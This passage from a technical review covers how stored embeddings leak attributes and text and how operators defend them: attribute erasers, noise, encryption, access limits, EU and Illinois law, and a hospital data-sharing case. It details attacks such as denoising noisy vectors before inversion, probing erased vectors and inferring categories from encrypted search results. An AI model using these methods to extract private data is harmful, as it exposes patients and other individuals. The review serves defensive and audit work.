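TC-LEACE hides the tube no better than LEACE, but recipients who use linear probes lose much less accuracy on the authorised diagnosis, 0.042 instead of 0.176. Recipients who use neural networks gain almost nothing from the change. An auditor reading the third row would wrongly conclude that TC-LEACE leaks more, because that row includes what can be inferred about the tube from the diagnosis alone.

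LEACE harmed diagnosis most for patients who had been treated. After erasure, a linear probe ranked an untreated pneumothorax above an X-ray with neither disease nor chest tube 81% of the time, but a treated one only 61% of the time. On the unaltered vectors, treated cases were easier to detect than untreated ones, which suggests that the probe had been relying on the tube.

The guarantee was also weak in the rarest group, patients with a tube and no pneumothorax, because the eraser had only about 100 of them from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. When the researchers fitted TC-LEACE on the vectors to be released, logistic regression's score fell to 0.502 and 0.483 within the two diagnoses, while LEACE still left it at 0.564 and 0.530. A hospital that has the labels should therefore fit the eraser on the data it will release.

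Erasure can make leakage worse. In tests by He and colleagues, an older method developed for chest X-ray embeddings raised a neural network's within-diagnosis AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142 over the unaltered vectors, depending on the encoder. The method, which makes the same adjustment as in the table of scores above, uses each patient's label to subtract the overall difference between groups. This gives patients with tubes a distinctive offset from others with the same diagnosis.

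### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

One pair of medical attributes can't show how often these problems arise, so He and colleagues repeated the experiment on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. They treated one attribute as the authorised task and another as the secret, for example smiling and high cheekbones. Eighty-five pairs had enough photographs in every combination of the two attributes, and their association b ranged in size from 0 to 0.684. The vectors came from four general-purpose image encoders.

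After LEACE, the average AUROC among people with the same task label was still between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the encoder. Between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original conditional leakage, measured as the AUROC's excess over 0.5, remained. TC-LEACE reduced the AUROC by less than 0.01 more.

The benefit to the authorised task depended on the strength of the association. He and colleagues measured how much accuracy a linear probe lost when comparing people who differ in the secret attribute. TC-LEACE avoided about two-thirds of this loss in the third of pairs with the strongest association. In the weakest third, it did slightly worse than LEACE because TC-LEACE removes up to two directions instead of one. The improvement across all 85 pairs did not pass the statistical test that the researchers had fixed in advance.

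They also derived a formula that predicts this loss from the unaltered vectors, with an average error of about 0.003, so an organisation can estimate the loss for linear probes before applying LEACE. He and colleagues advise anyone worried about neural-network attackers to control who gets the vectors or to look for a nonlinear eraser that works within each task label, though they don't provide one.

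### Face templates and TEMPER

Öztürk and colleagues did train their eraser against a neural network. TEMPER replaces each face template with a shorter one, and recognition then compares the shortened templates. Training has three parts:

1. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which templates vary most, and a linear map keeps only the first few dozen.
2. A classifier learns to predict sex from the shortened templates.
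3. The map changes to make the classifier as uncertain as possible, and the classifier trains again on the new templates.

Left alone, the third step could succeed by making every template identical, which would hide everyone's sex and also stop the system recognising anyone. TEMPER therefore penalises changes in the similarity between two photographs of the same person. Without the terms for an auxiliary reconstruction network, which made little difference, the map minimises

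loss = γ · average of (r · r′ − x · x′)² − λH

Here x and x′ are the original templates of two photographs of one person, and r and r′ are their shortened versions. H is the entropy of the classifier's predictions, which is highest when the classifier gives each sex a probability of one half. The constants γ and λ weight recognition and privacy.

After fixing the eraser, Öztürk and colleagues trained four types of attacker to predict sex from the shortened templates: logistic regression, a neural network with four hidden layers, nearest neighbours and a support vector classifier. They trained the attackers on templates with known labels and tested them on other people. Leakage is the balanced accuracy of the best attacker, where 50% is chance. The table gives the share of true matches that the system still recognised when set to wrongly accept one in 1,000 pairs of different people.

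| Method | Leakage at most 52.5% | At most 60% | At most 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPER | 82.4% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| FaRM | 76.7% | 80.0% | 84.6% |
| PE-MIU | 64.7% | 87.9% | 94.6% |
| PCA alone | 5.1% | 82.3% | 82.3% |

With the original templates, the system recognised 97.6% of true matches, and the best attacker identified sex correctly 96.0% of the time. TEMPER hid sex almost completely, but it missed about one true match in six, compared with one in forty for the original templates. FaRM was the best earlier method at TEMPER's level of leakage. For ethnicity in four groups, where chance is 25%, TEMPER kept 79.6% of true matches with leakage of at most 27.5%, while no earlier method kept more than 20.8%.

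Shortening the templates accounts for most of the reduction in leakage. Keeping 22 of the 512 dimensions with PCA, which uses no labels, reduced the leakage of sex from 96.0% to 58.4%. Training against the classifier brought it down to 52.2%. A company that stores long templates could therefore remove a good deal of demographic information without knowing anyone's sex or ethnicity, if it can accept more recognition errors.

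The near-chance figures depend on the attackers' training data. All four attackers learned from one photograph collection and attacked another. When Öztürk and colleagues instead trained attackers on half the people in the target collection, leakage of ethnicity exceeded 27.5% at every TEMPER setting they tested. For one setting it rose from 36.2% to 53.4%. An employee or partner with labels for part of a company's database could train this stronger kind of attacker.

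Öztürk and colleagues also trained a variant of TEMPER to test whether an attribute is gone once the classifier used in training can't predict it. That classifier did little better than chance at predicting sex (at most 51.8%), but a new neural network trained on the finished templates reached a balanced accuracy of at least 62.2%. A vendor therefore can't establish that an attribute has been removed just by showing that the classifier used in training fails to predict it.

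No version of this defence protects a person if the attacker already has another of their protected templates labelled with their sex. The attacker can match the two templates and read the label. Öztürk and colleagues point out that a template that identifies a person perfectly can't be independent of a fixed fact about them.

### Removing identity from general image embeddings

Some organisations want to remove identity and keep everything else. Companies that check documents for fraud, for example, may want to find duplicated or altered pictures without holding data that can be used to recognise faces. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the identity-verification company Persona, presents an eraser for general image encoders used in this way.

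A yes-or-no attribute has one difference between averages, but identity has as many averages as there are people. George and colleagues averaged the vectors of each of 320 people, subtracted the overall average, and found the directions along which the results varied most. With those directions as the columns of a matrix U, the eraser is

x′ = (I − UUᵀ)x, rescaled to length 1

The eraser removes 192 or 256 directions, depending on the encoder. For CLIP, whose vectors have 512 numbers, that is more than a third of the available directions.

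The attacker trained a linear matcher on known people and used it to decide whether two photographs showed the same new person. George and colleagues aimed for a threshold at which one in 10,000 pairs of different people would be wrongly matched. The table gives the share of true matches before and after erasure, with 16 training images per person. It also gives the effect of erasure on an unrelated task, recognising objects in the ImageNet collection.

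| Encoder | True matches, CelebA | True matches, VGGFace2 | ImageNet accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19.8% → 13.0% | 14.1% → 2.3% | 100.7% |
| DINOv2 | 5.7% → 4.4% | 1.6% → 1.5% | 99.2% |
| DINOv3 | 6.8% → 2.8% | 5.6% → 0.5% | 93.5% |
| SSCD | 9.8% → 4.4% | 4.5% → 0.5% | 83.3% |

For comparison, ArcFace, an encoder built to recognise people, matched 94.0% and 79.6%. The general encoders revealed far less identity even before erasure. George and colleagues describe the result of erasure as near chance, but with CLIP on CelebA the matcher still succeeded 13.0% of the time, when chance would be about 0.01%. The CelebA test also had only about 6,400 pairs of different people, too few to check an error rate of one in 10,000.

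A neural-network matcher also did very poorly after erasure, but George and colleagues caution that a stronger matcher might recover what remains. Attempts to reconstruct faces from the general encoders' vectors had nearly always failed before erasure, and erasure made no clear difference.

### Suppressing sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also be used to find what to remove. The obvious method is to set the features for an attribute to zero and rebuild the vector from the rest. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) compared this method with projection, using CLIP embeddings and an SAE with 16,384 features. They selected the features whose strengths differed most between photographs labelled male and female. For the projection, they trained a logistic regression on those features, used the regression to combine the features'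 encoder weights into one direction, and removed that direction from the original vector.

The bias score compares the mix of men and women in search results with the mix in the whole collection, and 0 means no difference. The usefulness score is the AUROC for predicting hair colour in the group where it was lowest.

| Method | Imbalance in search results | Hair colour, worst group |
|---|---|---|
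| No removal | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Features set to zero | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Projection | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Projection with interpolated weights | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Setting SAE features to zero left hair colour barely predictable in the worst group. Rebuilding a vector from an SAE loses information, and the deleted features may have helped represent hair as well as sex. Projection doesn't rebuild the vector, and it did better on both measures. Interpolating the encoder weights before projecting kept nearly all the accuracy but removed only about 30% of the imbalance, compared with 69% for projection alone.

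These results concern fairness, and balanced search results don't establish that sex can't be recovered from the vectors. Testing privacy would have required training new probes on the edited vectors. The method also needs images labelled with the attribute and a new SAE for each encoder. LEACE needs the same labels but no SAE, and it comes with a guarantee against linear probes, so SAE suppression hasn't yet shown an advantage for protecting shared vectors.

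### Every eraser contains a probe

The weights w in the LEACE formula are, up to scale, those of a linear probe trained to predict the attribute by minimising squared error. The direction that Bărbălau and colleagues remove also comes from a classifier, in their case one for sex. A defender therefore has to learn to read an attribute linearly to erase it this way.

The same direction can also steer a model. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that, for vectors rescaled to vary equally in every direction, the usual way of steering a concept out of a model is a special case of LEACE. Its framework can also switch a concept by subtracting twice as much as LEACE does, which reverses the difference between the groups' averages instead of removing it.

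A hospital might publish its eraser so that partners can treat new vectors in the same way. Anyone who has the formula can work out d and w from it, apart from their scale and which end of the direction means "tube". Those weights are useless against the erased vectors, because LEACE gives every one of them the same score:

w · r(x) = w · μ

The eraser's parameters can be used directly as a probe on unerased vectors from the same encoder, such as those in an earlier release or another hospital's store. This adds little for sex, since an attacker could train a probe on public data, but for an attribute that no public collection labels, sharing the eraser would reveal information learned from the hospital's private records.

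Secrecy might not prevent this. The equation means that the erased vectors don't vary along w, so someone with enough of them could use PCA to look for a direction with no variation. Rounding the vectors, or rescaling them to length 1, might obscure that direction. None of these studies tested such an attack.

A published eraser could also help an attacker mount a nonlinear attack on the release. The attacker would embed labelled public images, apply the eraser, and train a neural network on the erased embeddings. The attackers in He and colleagues' experiments didn't need the eraser, because they already knew the tube status of some patients in the release. Withholding the eraser would mainly hinder attackers without such labels.

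### Choosing what to erase

A defender must name each attribute before erasing it, while an attacker can search stolen vectors for any attribute. The defender also needs labels, so a hospital that doesn't record race can't fit a LEACE eraser for race without finding labelled patient data elsewhere. SAE features might help the defender find more attributes to erase, but the absence of a feature for an attribute is weak evidence that the vectors don't reveal it.

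Erasing each additional attribute removes at least one direction from the vectors, and some of those directions carry information that recipients need. When Sharma erased only age and sex from retinal vectors, the AUROC for glaucoma fell by 0.008 to 0.022 on one collection and by 0.032 to 0.090 on another. The loss was no longer detectable when Sharma compared patients of similar age and, where possible, the same sex, so the classifiers had probably been using age and sex as shortcuts. A recipient who relied on those shortcuts would still see accuracy fall.

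Öztürk and colleagues trained a separate TEMPER model for each attribute and left removing several at once to later work. Bărbălau and colleagues warn that reducing one bias can increase another, but they did not test this. The theorem of Stadler and colleagues implies that, even after a long list of attributes is removed, useful vectors will usually still reveal some attribute beyond the authorised label, possibly one that nobody thought to list.

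## Noise, encryption, access and law in running a vector store

Besides erasing named attributes, the operator of a vector store can add random noise to the vectors, encrypt them, or restrict who can access them and the encoder. These protections hide different information from different people, and none removes the operator's legal duties.

### Random noise

The simplest defence is to add a small random number to each dimension of a vector before storing or releasing it. Morris and colleagues found that this disrupts vec2text, which reconstructs a text by repeatedly comparing vectors. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, a common choice, moves a 768-dimensional vector by about 0.01 × √768 = 0.28, which is large for a vector of length 1.

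The noise affects a linear probe much less because the probe measures the vector along a single direction, where the typical shift is only 0.01. Suppose a probe's scores for men and women follow bell curves with centres 0.1 apart and standard deviations of 0.05. The noise widens each curve to √(0.05² + 0.01²) = 0.051, which lowers the probe's AUROC from 0.921 to 0.917. Noise that ruins a reconstruction can therefore leave sex almost as easy to infer as before.

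Differential privacy attaches a formal guarantee to noise. In the version used by Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, every noisy output y must satisfy

P(y from x) ≤ e^(ε · distance(x, x′)) · P(y from x′)

for any two original vectors x and x′. A smaller ε means more noise and less certainty about which original produced the output. At ε = 10, an output can be at most 2.7 times as likely to come from one vector as from another 0.1 away. For vectors a distance of 1 apart, the limit is about 22,000 times, so the guarantee hides only small differences.

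### Concentrating noise where the attribute is

Ordinary Laplace noise meets this guarantee by treating all directions alike. Tsai and colleagues' method, SPARSE, puts more of the noise into the dimensions that carry a chosen concept:

1. The operator lists the words to protect, and the software makes a second version of each training sentence without them.
2. A classifier learns to tell the embeddings of the two versions apart, with a penalty for using many dimensions. This gives each dimension a sensitivity m between 0 and 1.
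3. After rescaling the sensitivities to average 1, the software draws noise z with a probability density proportional to exp(−ε √(z₁²/m₁ + z₂²/m₂ + …)), so sensitive dimensions get more of it.

The table gives leakage from short clinical notes at ε = 10, measured as the share of sensitive words that reappear in the text vec2text reconstructs.

| Type of word | No noise | Laplace noise | SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|
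| Sex | 88% | 43% | 28% |
| Age | 58% | 32% | 29% |
| Disease | 70% | 23% | 18% |
| Symptom | 83% | 38% | 29% |

The 28% for sex isn't comparable to the 50% that someone would get by guessing, because a reconstruction that doesn't mention the patient's sex counts as a failure, whereas a probe always gives an answer. The experiment shows that fewer of these words reach the attacker's reconstruction, but Tsai and colleagues did not train a probe for sex on the noisy vectors, so sex may still be readable from them.

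A different attack can also recover more from the same vectors. With SPARSE noise added to the embeddings of a collection of everyday sentences, vec2text recovered 19% of the sensitive words, while a simple network that predicts which words a text contains recovered 30%.

Tsai and colleagues did not measure how useful the noisy clinical vectors remained. In a test of financial search, noise at the same ε cut the ranking score by 30%, from 33.6 to 23.5, and 32% of the sensitive words still leaked. Milder noise (ε = 20) kept nearly all the search quality, but 53% of the sensitive words leaked, compared with 77% without noise.

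The formal guarantee also provides almost no protection for anything the operator didn't choose to protect. Where a dimension's sensitivity is 0, the method substitutes one millionth, which makes a difference along that dimension count 1,000 times as much in the exponent. Operators also can't copy the value of ε from the experiments, which must have used a different scale from the published sampling procedure. Under that procedure, noise at ε = 10 would average 77 times the length of a normalised 768-number vector and make search impossible.

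SPARSE provides some evidence that the encoder concentrates certain concepts in particular dimensions. When Tsai and colleagues protected words for gender, leakage of those words fell by 61%, of similar words by 41%, and of unrelated words by 18%. They also tried choosing the dimensions with integrated gradients, an interpretability method that estimates how much each input number contributes to a model's output. With access to the attacker's model, this cut leakage on the everyday sentences from 19% to 12% and left the vectors slightly more useful, but few defenders will have that access.

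### Removing the noise again

Vec2text compares the stolen vector with the vector the encoder returns for each draft. Both vectors are noisy, so the difference between them contains both errors. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, calculate that the combined error has a typical length of 0.39, compared with 0.28 for one noisy vector. Their attack denoises both vectors before comparing them.

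The difficulty is that the attacker never sees a clean vector to learn from. Wang and colleagues use a formula from statistics that estimates a denoiser's error without one:

estimated error = ‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − nσ²

Here y is the noisy vector, h(y) the denoised one, n the number of dimensions and σ the noise level. The divergence, div h(y), measures how closely the output follows small changes in the input. A denoiser that changes nothing has a divergence of n, so its estimated error is nσ², which equals the average squared length of the noise. Training adjusts the denoiser to lower this estimate. The attacker can estimate σ to within about 1% by sending the encoder the same text ten times.

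On passages of up to 32 tokens, vec2text trained on noisy vectors scored 0.19 on BLEU, which measures matching word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. With the denoiser it scored 0.49, compared with 0.63 on clean vectors. On medical exam questions, which were not in its training data, the denoiser raised the score from 0.17 to 0.49. Doubling the noise reduced the denoiser's score on the original passages only to 0.40, so an operator gains little by varying the noise level or keeping it secret.

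Wang and colleagues tested only Gaussian noise, and their error formula depends on it. SPARSE's uneven noise might be harder to remove, but Tsai and colleagues' results don't show how well a denoiser trained for it would work. Noise is an even weaker defence when the encoder is open, because the attacker can compute clean vectors, add noise to them and train a denoiser on the pairs. An operator who uses noise should add it once and store the result, because if the system adds fresh noise at each release, an attacker can reduce the noise to a tenth by averaging 100 copies of a vector.

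Another defence against reconstruction is to store embeddings of questions that a document could answer, instead of the document's own embedding. In Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, a language model writes several such questions for each document. Reconstructions then recovered 27% of the document's words on average, or 34% when the attacker knew how the defence worked. Search worked about as well as it did without the defence. But a question such as "How should doctors treat asthma in pregnancy?" can reveal the sensitive fact even though it shares few words with the original document.

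### Encrypted face templates

Ordinary encryption protects the data on a stolen disk or backup. But the database must decrypt vectors to compare them, so anyone who controls the running system can read them. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer that only the holder of the secret key can read.

In *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks*, Kaushik, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2025) compressed each face template from 512 numbers to 64, encrypted it, and applied a transform designed to be irreversible. The table shows their results with the AdaFace encoder on photographs of 80 celebrities.

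| Protection | People identified | Sex | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| Transform only | 99.4% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| Strong Laplace noise | 1.3% | 48.1% | 54.7% |
| Compression and transform | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.3% |
| Compression, encryption and transform | 97.6% | 52.2% | 8.0% |

Strong noise hid the attributes but made the templates useless for recognition, while encryption hid them with little loss of recognition accuracy. The 8.0% for ethnicity is a poor measure of privacy, since always answering "white" would have been right about 80% of the time. The AUROCs in the last row, all between 0.49 and 0.51, are more informative, but they are unsurprising because the attacking classifier saw only encrypted text, and the output of good encryption looks random.

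The protection depends entirely on the secret key. Kaushik and colleagues include the transform as a second barrier in case the key leaks. The transform may then prevent an attacker from rebuilding the face, but a classifier can still predict sex correctly 96.8% of the time (fourth row).

Encryption also slows matching. Comparing two encrypted templates took 1.1 seconds with compression and 9.5 seconds without it. This could be acceptable for checking one person at a door, but searching a million templates one after another would take more than 12 days even with compression. An operator could shorten this by running comparisons in parallel.

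### What encrypted searches reveal

An encrypted database can still reveal which records each search returns. *More Than You Expect!* describes SAGE, an attack by a server that sees only these record numbers. For every pair of records, it calculates

closeness = searches that returned both / searches that returned either

Suppose two searches return both record A and record B, and a third returns only B. The closeness of A and B is 2/3, because two of the three searches returned both. Records about the same subject tend to appear together, so the server can sort them into groups without reading any vectors, but it needs outside knowledge to name the groups.

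The researchers tested two kinds of outside knowledge: each category's approximate share of the database, and the categories of 1% of the records. The server observed 2,000 searches, each returning 100 records.

| Collection | Categories | Always naming the largest | Shares known | 1% of labels known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 4 | 45.1% | 66.9% | 84.3% |
| Questions to a public forum | 10 | 31.8% | 36.1% | 64.9% |
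| Medical exam questions | 21 | 9.6% | 7.3% | 47.0% |
| Photographs of objects | 100 | 5.3% | 1.9% | 27.8% |

Knowing only the shares made the attack worse on the last two collections. A few known labels made a large difference, and a hospital's hosting company might obtain some from public records or from one of the hospital's patients. The attack does not depend on SAGE's more elaborate steps, since a simple method based on the nearest labelled record reached 79.8% on the news articles. It also does not need many searches, since SAGE reached 80.0% on that collection with only 100.

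The researchers repeated the test on Quiver, a database that slightly distorts vectors when encrypting them. At the strongest setting, its searches found only 69% to 77% of the records they should have returned, but the SAGE attack's accuracy with 1% of labels fell only from 84.3% to 84.2% on the news articles.

These categories are broad subjects, which strongly affect what a search returns. Sex or race may not affect the results enough for the attack to work. Changing the record numbers regularly helps if the server can't connect the old numbers to the new ones, but it helps much less if the server knows some labels after every change. Some search systems hide which records they return, but they require more computation and data transfer. Probes and sparse autoencoders are irrelevant to this attack because the server never sees a readable vector.

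### Access, query limits, identities and deletion

Many users of a vector store don't need to see the vectors. A search application can return documents without their vectors and set separate permissions for searching, exporting and writing. It can also accept only text queries, which prevents a user from submitting a probe's weights and retrieving the people who score highest. These controls take little effort, but they don't stop an administrator or an intruder with an administrator's password.

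Limiting queries to the encoder slows some attacks far more than others. An attacker limited to 10,000 texts a day would need almost two years to embed the seven million used to train Wang and colleagues' attack, but less than two and a half hours to embed 1,000 labelled examples for a probe. Matching a vector against a short list of diagnoses takes only a few queries. Attackers can weaken the limit by using multiple accounts, and it has no effect if anyone can download the encoder.

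A cap on exports helps against attackers who don't know the encoder. Jha and colleagues' translation attack, for example, needs tens of thousands of stolen vectors. The cap doesn't protect a person if the attacker already has both that person's vector and the right encoder.

Operators can store vectors under random numbers and keep the list connecting those numbers to names in a separate system. A thief who copies only the vectors may learn that record 4,817 belongs to somebody with diabetes, but not who that person is. This separation works poorly for face and voice templates, because someone with the encoder and a photograph or recording of a person can search for the matching template. An attacker can also recover names from text embeddings, as Morris and colleagues did with clinical notes. Removing names from text before embedding it is therefore safer than removing them only from the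 database.

Deletion has to cover every copy. Some vector indexes only mark a record as deleted and remove the vector later. Backups, compressed indexes, sparse codes and exported files may keep it longer. The operator can't recall vectors that partners have downloaded. Operators who delete the originals but keep the vectors lose the best check for tampering.

### When a vector is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whether or not people can read it. Under Recital 26, an organisation deciding whether someone is identifiable must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. A vector is personal data for a hospital that stores it beside a patient number or can link it to the patient through a separate list.

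It is less certain whether the same vector is personal data in somebody else's hands. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered a case in which an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, had collected comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors. The agency sent some of them to the firm Deloitte without names, and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that it hadn't told the people concerned. The Court held that such pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may be unable to identify the people. But it judged the duty to inform them from the agency's point of view at the time of collection.

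The case, *EDPS v SRB*, arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions. As Baker Botts's *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains, the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in the same words, so the ruling also matters to companies and hospitals. A hospital that plans to share vectors under random numbers must still tell patients who will receive them. Whether the recipient also holds personal data depends partly on the attacks described above. If the recipient could realistically recover a name from a text embedding or match a template to a photograph, the vectors would still fall under the GDPR even with the names removed.

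In 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, the European Commission proposed making the GDPR's definition of personal data depend on each holder's ability to identify people. The EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection authorities, urged lawmakers to reject the change, arguing that it went beyond the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. A compromise text among the member states had dropped it by May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), keeping the existing definition and adding wording on pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, so the GDPR's definition is unchanged as of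 December 2026.

### Inferred attributes and biometric categorisation

Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including data on health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, as well as biometric data used to identify people, such as face templates in a recognition system. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian law on declarations of interest, which the authorities published online with information about the person's spouse or partner, according to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. The Court of Justice held that data liable to reveal sensitive information indirectly also count as sensitive, so an organisation needs a lawful basis under both Article 6 and Article 9 to process them, according to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*.

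On a broad reading, this ruling could extend Article 9 to any personal vector from which a probe can predict an illness. The inference doesn't have to be certain. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), the Court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though the medicines were only probably for the buyer. But in both cases, anyone reading the records could draw the inference. Neither judgment settles whether the rule covers a weak statistical signal that only a trained classifier can detect.

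The EU's AI Act goes further: since February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that categorise individuals from their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. It makes an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. Searching customers' face templates for a feature that suggests their religion would probably break the ban, while labelling a research collection in the same way might not. The ban doesn't apply to text embeddings, which are not biometric data.

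Sex, age and health are not on the Act's banned list, but the Act classifies biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected attributes as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (Legance, 2026) reports that EU negotiators agreed in May to delay these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July and moved the start date to 2 December 2027.

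### Illinois's biometric law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, the best-known American biometric law, covers voiceprints, scans of face geometry and information derived from them that a company uses to identify someone. A private company must give written notice and obtain a written release before collecting such data, and may not sell them. It must destroy them once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A 2024 amendment limited each person to one award for repeated collection by the same method.

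The Act doesn't cover every face embedding. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the Act didn't cover numerical "face signatures" that Facebook had computed for people without accounts, because the company couldn't use them to identify those people. An operator that stores templates for recognition could hardly rely on that argument. The Act also excludes X-rays and other medical images used for diagnosis, and information captured from patients in a health care setting.

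### What a hospital should share

Suppose a European hospital has 20,000 chest X-rays, and a company wants to use them to build a pneumothorax detector. As in He and colleagues' study, the hospital will disclose each patient's diagnosis but not whether the patient has a chest tube. The table below shows the hospital's options, assuming its embeddings behave like those in the study. The third column gives the AUROC of the best attack for inferring chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

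| What the hospital shares | What the company can do | Attack on chest tubes | Control after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | Train a new encoder or any classifier | The best possible attack is at least as good as on embeddings | Contract only |
| Raw embeddings | Train classifiers for many conditions | 0.870 | Contract only |
| Embeddings after TC-LEACE | Detect pneumothorax almost as well | 0.767 | Contract only |
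| Results of approved queries | Train and test a detector on the hospital's computers | Depends on the queries | The hospital can refuse further queries |

The company needs one detector for a known diagnosis, so the hospital should share only query results. The company would send its training program, and the hospital would run it on the embeddings and return the detector with its test scores. A linear detector has only 769 numbers. In He and colleagues' data, it was almost as good as a neural network at detecting pneumothorax. It would probably also reveal less about which patients were in the training data, since Askari and Golnari's membership attack was much less accurate against a linear classifier.

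The hospital would have to check each program, because a company that can train a pneumothorax detector could ask for a chest-tube detector in the same way. The hospital should also return overall scores instead of lists of patients, because repeated lists would show which records belong together. This arrangement takes staff time and computing, and the company can't experiment as freely.

If the company needs months of experiments that the hospital can't run, embeddings treated with TC-LEACE are the next choice. The hospital should fit the eraser on the data it releases, use new random patient numbers, and test the erased embeddings with neural networks separately within each diagnosis. The contract should forbid identifying patients, inferring other attributes and passing the data on. The erasure removes only a little over a quarter of the measured leakage about chest tubes (the AUROC's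 excess over 0.5 falls from 0.370 to 0.267), and it doesn't target race, sex or other illnesses. If the hospital can't accept the remaining leakage, it shouldn't release the embeddings.

Raw embeddings are reasonable only for a recipient who is allowed to know about the tubes anyway, such as another hospital treating the same patients. The company needs the scans themselves if it must train a new encoder or have radiologists examine the images. The hospital is disclosing health data under the GDPR whether it shares scans, raw embeddings or erased embeddings. It needs a lawful basis and must tell patients who will receive the data, even if the company cannot identify them.

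## The case for and against publishing interpretability methods

A hospital can decide which embeddings to share, but not what researchers publish about the encoder that produced them. Publishing a new method for reading embeddings makes it available both to people who audit vector stores and to people who steal from them. The published debate about withholding such work mostly concerns language models, and its arguments only partly apply to stored embeddings.

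### The case for restraint

The case for withholding a method depends on four claims: the method gives attackers something they lack, some attackers have suitable vectors, nobody can take those vectors back, and defenders adopt fixes slowly.

The claim that attackers gain something is weak for attributes they can already name. Ordinary probes can extract many of these attributes, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave no average advantage in the 113-task comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues. But *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that classifiers using SAE features beat ordinary probes when both were trained on synthetic messages and tested on real ones. A thief who trains on public data and attacks a private store faces a similar difference between training and test data. However, Goodfire's classifiers labelled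 individual words using a language model's activations, and a stolen embedding has no separate words to label.

Inversion methods give attackers a much clearer gain, because they can recover text that no probe could.

The evidence that attackers can obtain vectors is better. *ALGEN* describes how a vector database could leak if someone compromises an AI agent's connection to it or an insider misconfigures it. The OECD's record of exposed databases shows that such leaks happen. However, a thief who finds the original emails with the vectors doesn't need to infer anything. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) lists situations in which an intruder might get only the vectors, such as a stolen backup of the search index or a hosted database whose page images are stored separately.

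The attacker usually has to know the encoder as well. In the same paper, an attacker who saw the vectors of a single page identified the right encoder in all 26,000 trials. The attacker chose from only 13 encoders, all public, so the result is weak evidence about stores that use a private encoder.

Nobody can take back a copied vector, and people can't replace their faces or medical histories as they would a stolen password. A method published in 2030 will therefore work on vectors stolen in 2026. But because leaks are permanent, there is also reason to warn operators early, before thieves copy more vectors. To compare the two effects, suppose thieves hold the vectors of a million people, and another 200,000 people's vectors leak each year. A researcher discovers an attack that somebody else would publish in two years anyway.

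Publishing now exposes the million people two years early, which adds 2 million person-years of exposure. If the publicity halves the number of leaks over those two years, it spares 200,000 people whose data might have stayed sensitive for 20 years. That prevents about 4 million person-years of exposure, so publishing is better. If the publicity prevents only a tenth of the leaks, it spares 40,000 people and prevents 800,000 person-years of exposure, so waiting is better. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether operators respond to warnings.

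Defenders seem to respond slowly. Song and Raghunathan showed in 2020 that embeddings leak information. Six years later, Elaasar and Lopes still describe it as common to believe that embeddings are private by construction, though they did not measure how common. The vector stores in Wanger's survey also lacked built-in checks on their contents. Publishing a method does more harm when defenders are slow, but withholding it doesn't speed them up. A delay helps only if someone uses the time, for example to warn the largest operators privately.

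### The case for openness

Supporters of openness can reply that attackers already have adequate tools, since logistic regression is part of standard free software and the candidate matching of Zhu and colleagues doesn't need labels. But a method can make an attack easier without making it newly possible, and people carry out easy attacks more often. An intruder who would never collect labels for 50 attributes might type 50 phrases into a program like the one Todorov and colleagues built for face templates. This is a reason for caution about releasing finished software, but not about publishing the idea behind it.

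Auditors also need these tools, and they can often use them better than thieves can. A hospital has the original scans and records, so it can check what an SAE feature represents, while a thief has to guess from public examples. But the hospital's task is harder because it must find every serious leak, while a thief needs to find only one.

A search that finds nothing can therefore create false confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends that researchers state what share of a model they examined. In its example, a search for deception that covers 30% of a model's computations could miss deception in the other 70%. An auditor of embeddings should likewise list the attributes and classifiers tested and avoid calling the vectors anonymous.

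Researchers might be able to keep audit tools secret by giving them only to a few large companies, but clinics, shops and small software firms also run vector stores. If researchers approved all of these operators, the tools would not stay secret for long.

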